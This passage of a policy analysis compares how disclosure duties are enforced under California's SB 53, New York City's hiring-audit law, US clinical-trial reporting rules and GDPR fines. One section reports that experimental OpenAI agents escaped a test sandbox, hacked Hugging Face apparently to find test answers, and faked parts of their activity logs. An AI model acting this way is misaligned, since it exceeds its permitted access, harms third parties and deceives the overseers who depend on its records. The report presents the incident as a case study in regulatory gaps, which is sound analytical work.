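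The dispute gives other developers a reason to promise less. Suppose one company writes that it will not release a model scoring above 60% on a named hacking test until an outside evaluator has approved its safeguards. Another writes that it will apply the safeguards it considers appropriate. If both release a dangerous model in a hurry, the Attorney General can prove a breach by the first company with a test score and a date. To prove a breach by the second, the Attorney General would have to show that the company did not consider its safeguards appropriate. The first company made the more useful promise but took on more of the legal risk, and its lawyers would probably raise this at the next annual review.

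Stelling and colleagues found that vague frameworks were common before SB 53 took effect, so the law did not create the problem. Companies have also weakened firmer promises. The Future of Life Institute reported in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain dangers, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Competition alone could explain this, but a law that penalises only broken promises adds to the pressure to weaken them. The main deterrent is that a developer has to loosen its framework in public.

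Courts could reduce the incentive to write ambiguous safety frameworks. In contract law, a judge who cannot otherwise settle an unclear term may interpret it against the party that wrote it. If judges read safety frameworks the same way, a company would gain nothing from an ambiguous term. This would not help with a promise to do whatever the company thinks appropriate, because such a promise is clear but almost impossible to break.

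### Incidents below the threshold

In July 2026 experimental OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. It meant to confine them to a "sandbox", a test environment with no route to the open internet. The models got out and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test.

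About 700 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI has said it learned of its models' escape only days later, when Hugging Face told it about the attack. It announced the incident on 21 July.

The state did not regard the hack as a critical safety incident. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said it "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the news site Mission Local. Most of the definition plainly does not cover the hack. Nobody was reported hurt, which rules out the provisions on stolen weights and loss of control, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. Only the provision on models that deceive their developer could still apply.

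SB 53's exclusion for evaluations applies only to the deception provision, and only to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, later found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. A lawyer could therefore argue that the models had deceived their developer outside any test of deception. The state would then have to decide whether the deception showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", and SB 53 does not specify how to measure an increase.

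A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that legislators never meant SB 53 to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. Some threshold is sensible, because an office that receives thousands of trivial reports may miss a serious one. But three of the four provisions require actual harm, so they exclude near misses, from which officials could learn the most before anyone is hurt. Similar break-ins by models from Anthropic and Meta, which the companies disclosed themselves, also fell outside the law.

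Another weakness is that California's 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its models badly will discover fewer incidents and have fewer to report. In August, OpenAI proposed a rule that would address this, asking California to require monitoring of models during training and testing for serious events such as breaking into computer systems (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, warned that the proposal could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that cannot afford such monitoring, but added that the safeguards might be needed anyway. Limiting the duty to large frontier developers would address much of his objection.

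Attorney General Rob Bonta did not need a breach of SB 53 to start investigating. The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent* reported that fifteen state attorneys general had already demanded that OpenAI preserve every record of the attack. Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena for information on 30 September. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco.

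The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a law on public nuisance, which is an interference with rights that a whole community shares. The caption does not cite SB 53, but that law may still have a role in the case, because a plaintiff can use a breach of another statute to show that a practice was "unlawful". The complaint's allegation that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" closely resembles SB 53's compliance duty.

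Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control, but ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. He also accuses it of answering his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint states that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. If none of these incidents met SB 53's threshold, OpenAI broke no incident-reporting duty by not disclosing the rest. The state can still argue that its public reassurances were misleading, but that is harder to prove than a missed deadline.

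The state wants court orders that would make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also seeks repayment of money wrongly obtained, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. As with SB 53, the penalty depends heavily on how the court counts violations. If it treated 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalty would be $400,000. If it counted every misleading message that reached a customer, the penalty could be far larger. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at only $1,250 per violation.

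OpenAI objects that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that, according to company spokesperson Drew Pusateri, OpenAI has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. On the state's reading, those reports went beyond what SB 53 required. But OpenAI chose to limit their scope, and Mission Local reported that the outside investigators agreed not to examine how effective the company's safeguards were or how well it had responded.

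Euronews reported in October 2026 that the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this kind of testing therefore falls outside the Act. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, however, and it is unclear whether it covers OpenAI's test, which was planned for a laboratory but ended on another company's servers.

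### Companies that decide whether the law applies

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has regulated automated tools that employers use to choose between candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for racial and gender bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached by other means. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one consideration among several can decide that the law does not apply, and need not tell anyone.

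For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not conclude that the 373 employers with no published audit had broken the law. Some might have used no automated hiring tool, others might have used one that they judged to be outside the law, and the rest might have ignored their duty. An outsider cannot tell which of these explanations applies to an employer, just as buyers in Ronald Dye's model cannot tell why a seller is silent.

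Auditors compare the rate at which a tool selects each group with the rate for the most favoured group. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination, and nearly all the published audits reported ratios above that. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result also had a strong reason to decide that the law did not apply to it.

City officials did little to resolve the uncertainty. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller found that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Few rejected applicants would know that an algorithm had scored them, let alone that the employer owed them an audit. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's information line did not reach the department. The department had found one case of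 non-compliance among the 32 companies it reviewed, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

Fines run from $500 to $1,500 for repeat violations, and each day of unlawful use counts separately, so a year of it could cost an employer more than $500,000. That is a meaningful sum for many employers, so the fines were not the main weakness. However, they don't deter employers if the city cannot tell which ones owe an audit.

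Frontier developers are far fewer, and a newspaper could plausibly name the five largest. But SB 53's coverage depends on how much computing power a company has used for training, which outsiders can only estimate. A company just below the threshold, or one that claims to be, does not have to explain why it has disclosed nothing. The Legislature evidently saw this problem, because it told the state's Department of Technology to consider, when recommending new definitions, whether outsiders can verify which companies are covered.

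### Duties that outsiders can check

When it is unclear which companies a law covers, the simplest remedy is an official list. New York and Illinois will have a partial one in 2027, when large developers must file disclosure statements, but a company that believes it is exempt will not file. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring providers to notify the Commission within two weeks when a model meets the threshold for systemic risk. The Commission can also designate models itself, and it must publish a list of them. A state could name the companies it believes its law covers and let any of them object by producing its computing records. If New York City had kept such a list of employers, the students could have compared it with their 18 audits and counted the breaches.

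Developers should not control their own deadlines. SB 53 lets a developer choose a "reasonable schedule" for sending summaries of internal risk assessments. It also requires only a summary of "any assessment", so a developer that does no assessments does not have to send anything. A better rule would require an assessment and a summary by the end of each quarter. For incidents, the deadline could run from when the developer finds out or when an outsider tells it, whichever comes first. Hugging Face's message to OpenAI would then have been a recorded starting point.

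Frameworks would be harder to weaken if the law specified their contents. For each dangerous capability, a law could make the developer name the test it uses, the result that triggers action, the safeguard that follows and the person who decides. This is compatible with the light regulation that Wiener promised, because the law would not have to set the level of safety. A framework with no trigger for cyberattacks would be defective, and the Attorney General could prove it from the text alone. Tests go out of date quickly, so developers would have to be free to change them, but they should publish the change before releasing a model that depends on it, rather than up to 30 days afterwards. OpenAI and the Midas Project could then have argued before GPT-5.3-Codex reached customers.

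Companies can satisfy a checklist with weak entries, such as an easy test or a trigger set far too high. But their rivals, customers and regulators could see those weaknesses, which they cannot do when a company promises "appropriate" safeguards.

The last rule would require each listed developer to state every quarter either what incidents it has had or that it has nothing to report. A missing statement would be as easy to notice as a missing pay report. If a statement was false, the Attorney General would have a specific claim to disprove and could ask the person who signed it how they knew it was true. But the statement's usefulness would depend on how an incident is defined. On the state's reading of SB 53, OpenAI could truthfully have declared in July 2026 that it had nothing to report. To be useful, the declaration would have to cover what a model did, such as entering another organisation's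 computers without permission, whether or not anyone was hurt.

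## Clinical trial reporting and the fines that were never imposed

A duty with clear terms and a large fine can still have little force if the authority never imposes it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA) requires the companies, universities and others that run clinical trials to publish many of their results. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, can seek more than $5 million a year over a single trial, but it has never fined anyone under the Act.

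As with AI, the people who test a medicine learn things about it that its users don't know, and they may prefer to keep bad news to themselves. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018) summarised earlier research on drugs for depression, anxiety and psychotic disorders. Nearly all the trials with positive results had been published in journals, but 80% to 90% of the trials with negative or unclear results had either not been published or been published in a form that misleadingly suggested success.

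### From a missed deadline to a fine

The Act covers trials that give participants a treatment rather than only observing them, that have some connection to the United States, and that test a product the FDA regulates. Phase 1 trials, the first small tests of a drug in people, are exempt, and so are feasibility studies of devices. The sponsor, whoever is legally responsible for the trial, must generally submit a summary of the results to ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database, within a year after researchers finish collecting data on the main outcome. Sponsors can sometimes get more time, for example by showing good cause.

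Enforcement usually begins with a letter called a pre-notice. In March 2026 the FDA sent one to Duchesnay, a Canadian company, about a trial of a medicine for nausea in pregnant adolescents. By June 2022 Duchesnay had entered results into the database's submission system but had never completed the process. The FDA asked the company to check its records and reply within 30 days, after which officials would look at the trial again.

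If the FDA then concludes that results are overdue, it sends a notice of noncompliance, a formal letter that gives the sponsor 30 days to correct the violation. Russo (2026) reported in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that Duchesnay and Addex Pharma each received one in October, Duchesnay's presumably over the same trial.

The large fines can start only when those 30 days have passed. The Act allows up to $10,000 for all the violations in one proceeding, plus up to $10,000 for each further day that the results are missing. With inflation the daily maximum has risen to $15,107, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA sends notices to more than 2200 sponsors*. For one trial over one year, that comes to

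365 × $15,107 = $5,514,055

This is more than five times California's maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53, and it can apply to much smaller companies than the ones SB 53 penalises.

The daily fine is not backdated to the original deadline. Craven (2021), in *FDA could do more to enforce ClinicalTrials.gov reporting requirements*, described how Acceleron Pharma finished a trial in June 2017 and ignored a pre-notice in July 2020. The FDA sent a notice of noncompliance in April 2021, when the results were nearly three years past the ordinary deadline. Acceleron reported them within a month, so it owed no daily fine.

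A sponsor that cares only about the fine therefore has little reason to report on time, because it can wait for the second letter and report then. The FDA could still seek the one-off $10,000, but it generally asks for money only if the sponsor lets the 30 days pass, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *Open Up Your Eyes*. In Becker's formula, the expected penalty for waiting is close to zero, however high the daily maximum is.

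The 60-day cure period that business groups wanted in California would have had a similar effect. It would have let companies miss the release-date deadline without penalty and publish only when the Attorney General asked.

### How many results are missing

In 2026 the FDA announced that 29.6% of the studies "highly likely" to fall under the reporting duty had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov. *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities*, a post by TranspariMED, which campaigns for the publication of trial results, cites an independent tracker that puts the share at 21.5%. The University of Oxford's Bennett Institute runs the tracker, *Who’s sharing their clinical trial results?*, which it set up because the FDA was not publicly tracking compliance.

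The two figures differ mainly because nobody has an exact list of the trials that the Act covers, so the FDA and the tracker each have to approximate one. TranspariMED blames the drafting of the law, which forces officials to check each trial's files to decide whether it is covered. The FDA and the tracker may also have looked at different years. King & Spalding's *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov* notes that the FDA did not disclose the period it examined or how many of the trials involved drugs rather than devices. The agency told Undark magazine that it had searched for trials more than a year past completion. If it did not exclude trials whose sponsors had lawfully obtained more time, 29.6% is too high.

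Older estimates showed worse compliance, especially with deadlines. Ramachandran, Morten and Ross (2021), in *Strengthening the FDA’s Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements*, cited research showing that about 60% of covered trials missed the deadline and that more than 30%, almost 3,000 trials, had not reported at all. Of 3,951 industry trials, 43.2% had complied fully. Only 17 of the 40 American universities with the most covered trials had a clean record.

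The fall from "more than 30%" to 21.5% may be progress, but the FDA's own figure would suggest almost no change in five years. On either figure, at least a fifth of the results the public should have are missing, almost two decades after Congress made reporting compulsory.

### Letters to about one sponsor in a hundred

*Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) counts 232 pre-notices sent by the FDA between 2013 and April 2026. By July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on notices and penalties listed eight notices of noncompliance and no fines. The October letters bring the number of notices to ten.

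| Step | Number | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-notice | 232 | 2013 to April 2026 |
| Notice of noncompliance | 10 | April 2021 to October 2026 |
| Fine | 0 | Since the Act passed in 2007 |

The FDA sent three-quarters of the pre-notices in the last five years of that period, at about 35 a year. In 2026 it identified more than 3,000 trials whose results appeared to be missing or incomplete. At that rate, it would need more than 80 years to send a pre-notice for each of them, and a sponsor with one overdue trial has roughly a 1% chance of receiving one in any given year.

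Britain's equality regulator also imposed no fines for late pay reports, but it wrote to late employers within months. The American law carries a much larger penalty, but not every sponsor that misses the deadline gets a letter.

### What happened after 57 pre-notices

When the FDA writes to sponsors about missing results, they usually report them. Ramachandran and her co-authors used a freedom of information request to obtain every pre-notice the agency sent from 2013 to April 2021. Of the 58 pre-notices, 57 concerned missing results. More than 90% of those 57 recipients had reported by August 2021, and those that reported after the letter took a median of 22 days.

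The study has no control group, so it cannot show how many of these sponsors would have reported anyway. Those that received letters in 2013 also had eight years to report, which makes the 90% figure less impressive than it looks. The speed of the responses is better evidence that the letters worked. If half of all sponsors with overdue results would report within a year without prompting, only about 4% would do so in a typical three-week period. Roughly 45% of the recipients reported within about three weeks of the letter, and coincidence is a poor explanation for a gap that large.

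It is much harder to say whether other sponsors would respond equally well. The FDA chose which sponsors received pre-notices, and most were companies. It sent none to federal agencies, although the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, was responsible for many trials with missing results. Ramachandran told Craven that there "really wasn't any kind of rhyme or reason" to the selection. But a haphazard selection can still be biased, and officials may have favoured sponsors that still existed and could be expected to answer. The agency has since acknowledged that it closed some cases without results because, for example, the company was defunct.

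The letters also don't show that attention from a regulator works without a threat behind it, because each one warned of fines of more than $10,000 a day and possible prosecution. A company that received one in 2014 or 2020 could not know that the FDA would never follow through. Managers may have responded because they feared the fine, or simply because they disliked being on a regulator's list. If they feared the fine, the letters should become less effective as the years without one add up, but there is little sign of that so far. The FDA has sent more than 230 pre-notices, and only ten of those cases have led to a notice of noncompliance, though some recent ones still may.

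The result suggests that a letter would probably also get a missing AI model report filed, but not a report of an incident that officials have never heard of.

### The emails of March 2026

On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for more than 3,000 trials whose results appeared to be missing or may not have passed the database's quality checks. In the announcement, Marty Makary, then the commissioner, accused companies of "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results" and keeping them from patients.

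The messages were automated emails rather than formal pre-notices. The FDA left sponsors to check whether the Act covered their trials, so it did not have to prove this for each one. TranspariMED had proposed this method, and its founder, Till Bruckner, expected the emails to prompt sponsors to report hundreds of missing results. He argued that they would also reduce the work of later enforcement, since officials would have fewer doubtful cases to review by hand.

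Others thought the FDA had been patient enough, and TranspariMED noted that two of them spoke to the New York Times. Christopher Morten, who helped bring a petition for stronger enforcement, worried that the emails would be "more symbolic than substantive". Holly Fernandez Lynch, of the University of Pennsylvania, urged the agency to "just drop the hammer" and impose fines.

The disagreement depends partly on why results go missing. Wicks and Clissold, lawyers who write about FDA rules, think Makary's charge of deliberate concealment fits only a limited number of cases. In their experience, the usual causes are missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who is responsible, and sometimes the original sponsor no longer exists. Duchesnay's half-finished submission looks more like this than like a cover-up. For forgetfulness, a reminder makes more sense than a fine of $15,107 a day.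 But a company that is hiding a failed trial to protect its share price already knows about the deadline, so an automated email gives it no new reason to comply.

Nobody appears to have published a count of the trial results reported after the emails. TranspariMED said it would request the list of recipients and check which had since reported. The FDA could have produced much better evidence by emailing a random half of the sponsors first and the other half six months later. The difference in reporting between the two groups would have measured the effect of the emails directly, and the delay would have done little harm because the trials were often already years overdue.

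The agency described the emails as an extra step before it considered further action, so officially they do not replace fines. They may still replace them in practice, depending on what happens to sponsors that ignored the emails. The October notice to Duchesnay does not show that the agency followed up on the emails, because the company received its pre-notice 13 days before they went out. The agency's priorities may also have changed. Makary has left, and in November *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported that the FDA seemed to have stopped publishing the letters in which it declines to approve a drug.

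### Why the FDA has not fined anyone

The agency gave its reasons in a letter rejecting most of the petition that Morten had helped bring for Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a campaign group. The petitioners asked for at least 250 pre-notices a year, and fines for sponsors that ignored a notice of noncompliance. FDA (2024) replied that no software could reliably identify which trials the Act covers, so staff have to read confidential documents for each one. It said this takes time from other work, such as reviewing inspections of the companies and doctors who run trials.

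Imposing a fine takes the FDA far more work than sending a letter. The agency must prove the violation on the balance of the evidence, so it has to choose documents and witnesses before it files a case. The sponsor has a right to a hearing before an administrative judge, and can then appeal to a board within the health department and after that to a federal court. If the sponsor reports as soon as the case begins, the fine might be only a few thousand dollars. Congress also gave neither the FDA nor the NIH any new money to enforce the Act, as Ramachandran and colleagues noted.

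These reasons explain why the agency refused a quota. They are good reasons to bring few cases, but weaker reasons never to bring one. By the time the FDA issues a notice of noncompliance, it has already done the laborious work of deciding that the Act covers the trial. One fine might also influence sponsors that the agency has no time to pursue, much as a fine for one American paper mill reduced pollution at others in the same state.

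A simpler explanation for the lack of fines is that the FDA fines only sponsors that ignore its final warning, and hardly any have. When the FDA wrote its reply, it had issued five notices of noncompliance, and all five cases were resolved. Critics who want tougher enforcement might therefore gain more from the 250 letters than from the fines. The FDA did grant one of the petitioners' requests by publishing its pre-notices since December 2023, so a sponsor that receives one now also risks some embarrassment.

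The states with AI laws should find it much easier to prove that the law covers a company, except when the company is close to the computing threshold. New York has also avoided the funding problem by making large developers pay for the office that oversees them. Contested penalty cases will still be expensive, and an Attorney General who can seek a penalty of at most $1 million may well share the FDA's view that a letter is better value.

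### Journals, grants and drug approvals

The most successful early pressure on researchers came from journal editors. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members run several leading medical journals, announced that they would not publish trials that researchers had not entered in a public register. The policy took effect in 2005. Between May and October of that year the number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov rose by 73%, from 13,153 to 22,714, according to an analysis by Deborah Zarin and colleagues in the New England Journal of Medicine. Part of the increase was a backlog, because the editors had set a September deadline for registering trials already under way.

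Few legal penalties are nearly as easy to impose, as severe and as likely to be applied as a journal's refusal to publish an unregistered trial. An editor can check a registration number in a minute and reject a paper without a hearing. The researcher stands to lose the main reward for years of work, and because a journal that enforces the rule checks every submission, a violation is almost certain to be caught.

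However, Zou and colleagues point out that journals followed the rule voluntarily and could still publish unregistered trials. The rule also required only registration, not reporting of results, and a company that wanted to hide a trial could avoid the rule by not publishing in a journal. Its lasting value was that it put many more trials on a public list, which lets outsiders see whose results are missing.

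Universities have more to fear from losing grants. The Act requires the NIH to withhold money from grantees that fail to report, but as of 2021 the agency had historically declined to take enforcement action of its own. In August 2022 federal auditors found that the NIH had not ensured that the trials it funded complied. Keyes, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* that the NIH has since sent more than 300 letters of potential noncompliance to grantee organisations.

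Keyes and colleagues surveyed 162 American academic organisations in 2023 and compared the answers with those from an earlier survey. The share with a policy on reporting results had risen from 35% to 68%, and the median staff time for this work from 8% of a full-time job to 50%. It is unclear how much of this is due to the threat to grants, because journalists had also named 40 institutions with poor records, and a later check found large improvements there. The unused fine may have helped a little too. Administrators remind researchers of it each time the government adjusts the amount for inflation, although Keyes and colleagues call its effectiveness "unknown" until the FDA imposes one.

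Reporting is close to complete for trials that help a drug reach the market. Zou and colleagues examined 142 trials behind 37 drugs for neurological and psychiatric conditions that the FDA approved between 2005 and 2014. Sponsors had posted results for all 41 trials that fell under the 2007 Act, compared with 10% of the 101 earlier ones. Before the Act, trials with positive results were about one and a half times as likely to be published in a journal as the others. After the Act, every trial was published, regardless of its results.

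The FDA's power to refuse approval does not explain this. Under the rules of the time, results were due 30 days after approval, so the FDA could not have held up a drug because they were missing. The agency does have some leverage, since companies that apply to sell a drug must certify that they have complied with the reporting rules, and the FDA can seek a fine if the certification is missing or knowingly false. But companies probably saw little point in hiding results, because the FDA publishes its own reviews of the drugs it approves and much of the bad news would come out anyway. The sample also includes only trials of approved drugs, and companies have the most to hide when a drug fails to win approval.

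Still, companies that regularly deal with a regulator seem to report more. FDA inspectors had visited more than 430 sponsors and researchers by October 2023 and found few breaches of the reporting rules, a far better record than the national figures. The pattern is similar in France, where a European regulation also allows fines. Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026) reports that private sponsors had made results available within three years for 69% of the trials they completed in 2021, compared with 21% for public sponsors. A drug company will need the regulator's approval for its next product, which a public hospital may never have to seek. Frontier developers don't need California's approval to release a model, so the state lacks comparable leverage over them.

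## Turnover-based fines under the GDPR

Unlike the FDA, Europe's privacy regulators impose fines, some of them very large, under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR has governed the use of personal data in the European Union since May 2018 and requires organisations to disclose how they use that data. By January 2026, regulators had announced fines of about €7.1 billion, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026). As in the AI Act, the maximum fine rises with a company's worldwide turnover, so the GDPR offers more than eight years of evidence on whether very large fines get companies to disclose.

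### How regulators arrive at an amount

Article 83 sets two maximum fines. The higher is 4% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €20 million, whichever is greater. It applies to violations of the law's basic principles and of people's rights over their data. Those rights include the ones in Articles 12 to 14, which require an organisation to tell people clearly what it does with their data, why, and who else receives it. The lower maximum, 2% or €10 million, applies to violations of Article 33, which requires an organisation to report a data breach to its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

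By Becker's reasoning, the GDPR should set a higher maximum fine for hiding a data breach than for a poor privacy notice, not a lower one, because a hidden breach is much harder to discover. The AI Act avoids this problem by setting one maximum for both kinds of duty.

National regulators used to choose very different amounts for similar conduct. In response the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which they all sit, drafted a common method in 2022, as The National Law Review's *Thought Top 250 GDPR Fines Were High* explained. The EDPB guidelines have five steps:

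1. Identify the conduct and decide whether it amounts to one infringement or several.
2. Set a starting amount from the article broken, the seriousness of the breach and the company's turnover.
3. Raise or lower it for aggravating and mitigating circumstances, such as earlier breaches or efforts to limit the harm.
4. Check that the result is within the legal maximum.
5. Check that it is effective, proportionate and large enough to deter.

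In the second step, the regulator sets a starting amount of up to 10% of the legal maximum for a violation of low seriousness, 10% to 20% for a medium one, and 20% to 100% for a grave one. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine for giving users a poor privacy notice is €800 million, so a regulator that rates the violation as medium would start between €80 million and €160 million. The maximum for reporting a data breach a few days late is €400 million, so a rating of low would put the starting amount at €40 million or less.

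The guidelines also let regulators cut the starting amount for the smallest firms to as little as 0.2% of its original value, because the fixed maximum fine can far exceed a small company's turnover. Taylor Wessing's *EDPB at a glance* (2022) gives the example of a start-up with a turnover of €500,000 that sells sensitive customer data. The calculation begins from the fixed maximum of €20 million, which is forty times the company's annual turnover.

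The size of a fine also depends on whether it is based on the turnover of the company or of its whole corporate group. A Danish court fined the furniture company ILVA about €13,300 for keeping customer data too long, using the company's own turnover. On appeal, a higher court used the group's turnover and raised the fine to about €200,700, according to the EDPB (2026).

### Three fines for failures to disclose

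Most of the largest GDPR fines were for how a company used data rather than for failing to disclose that use. The three decisions below concern disclosure, although the Italian one also covers other breaches.

| Company | Failure to disclose | Time from inquiry to decision | Fine | Share of annual revenue | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | Unclear information about its use of personal data | 32 months | €225 million | About 0.3% (Facebook group) | Under appeal |
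| Twitter | Late report of a data breach | 23 months | €450,000 | About 0.015% | Paid |
| OpenAI | Unreported data breach and poor privacy information | 19 months | €15 million | About 0.4% | Annulled |

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) began investigating WhatsApp in December 2018. It concluded that the company had not properly explained what it did with people's data, including what it shared with other Facebook companies. Those affected included people who had never used WhatsApp but whose phone numbers were in a user's contacts. In December 2020 the DPC proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million. Other national regulators objected, and the European Data Protection Board ordered the DPC to find additional violations and substantially increase the fine, as PPC Land's *Europe's top court hands data controllers new weapon against privacy watchdogs* reported. The final fine was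 at least four and a half times the DPC's proposal, but only about 8% of the legal maximum.

WhatsApp has not paid the fine. The company challenged the EDPB's decision, and a lower EU court dismissed the case in 2022 without considering whether WhatsApp had broken the law. In February 2026, more than seven years after the inquiry began, the EU's highest court held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) that the challenge was admissible and sent the case back to the lower court. The EU courts had still not ruled on whether WhatsApp broke the law.

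The DPC's decision also ordered WhatsApp to correct its privacy notices within three months. The company disputed the finding but published a longer and clearer European policy in November 2021 in response to the order, while the fine itself has so far led only to litigation. However, ignoring the order would have exposed WhatsApp to another fine of up to 4% of turnover, so it may have complied partly to avoid one.

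Twitter's case is the closest to an AI incident report. A bug in its Android app had made some users' private tweets public. An outside researcher reported the bug on 26 December 2018, and by 3 January staff at the American parent company had recognised a possible data breach. They did not follow the company's procedure, so its data protection officer did not hear about it until 7 January. Twitter notified the DPC the next day, about two days late.

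The DPC held that the 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach could start before the right employee learned of it. California's Attorney General could make the same argument about the word "discovering" in SB 53, since otherwise a developer could gain time by passing bad news along slowly. The DPC first proposed a fine of at most $300,000. The EDPB told it to go higher, but the final fine was still less than 1% of the legal maximum of about $60 million.

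Italy's regulator, the Garante, fined OpenAI in November 2024. It found that the company had never notified it of a breach on 20 March 2023, when some ChatGPT users could see the titles of other people's conversations. It also found that OpenAI had told people too little about how it used their data, had lacked an adequate legal basis for training on it, had not checked users' ages and had failed to run a public information campaign that the Garante had ordered. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported that OpenAI called the decision "disproportionate" and said the fine was nearly twenty times its revenue in Italy over the period. The fine was small relative to OpenAI's worldwide revenue, which was reportedly about $3.7 billion in 2024.

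A court in Rome annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 without deciding whether OpenAI had broken any of these duties. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary four days after the data breach, and the DPC recognised it as the company's European base in February 2024. According to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), the court held that the Garante should then have handed the case to Ireland, because the Garante had not yet reached a final decision. Other European regulators had already handed over their cases. The allegations remain open, and three years after the breach the DPC had yet to rule on them.

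### Fines imposed and fines paid

Only 1.3% of cases before national regulators between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine, according to the privacy campaign group noyb's calculation from EDPB statistics (*Only 1.3% of cases before EU DPAs result in a fine*, 2025). The rate ranged from 6.84% in Slovakia to 0.03% in the Netherlands, and was 0.26% in Ireland.

These percentages understate the risk to a company that has broken the law, because the cases include complaints that had no merit or that a company resolved by handing over the data. noyb's comparison with the 3.7 million speeding tickets that Spain issued in 2022 is imperfect, since police issue a ticket when they believe they have found a violation, while a complaint is only an allegation. Still, some regulators rarely impose fines. Portugal's opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and imposed two fines totaling €47,000, according to PPC Land's *Italian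 court kills OpenAI's EUR15m fine and it wasn't even close*.

According to the EDPB's country figures, regulators across Europe imposed 2,161 fines in 2025, worth about €1.16 billion in total. Ireland and France imposed 88 of these fines, which made up 88% of the total value. The remaining 2,073 averaged about €69,000. Slovakia, which had the highest rate of fines in noyb's figures, imposed 542 of them, at an average of under €900.

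Companies have not paid the largest fines. The *Fines* page of Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), updated in April 2026, lists 35 entries worth just over €4 billion. The DPC had collected 21 of them, worth about €20 million, or 0.5% of the total. One fine on Meta accounted for €17 million of that, and every larger fine was under appeal. The others that had paid were mostly Irish public bodies, banks and small organisations. By September the total had grown to about €4.5 billion, with barely €20 million paid, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026).

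Irish law explains much of this gap. A fine becomes payable only when a court confirms it, and the DPC cannot collect it while an appeal is pending, so appealing is worthwhile for a large company even if it expects to lose. If the company can earn 8% a year on its money and pays a €225 million fine seven years late without interest, the delay reduces the real cost to about €131 million.

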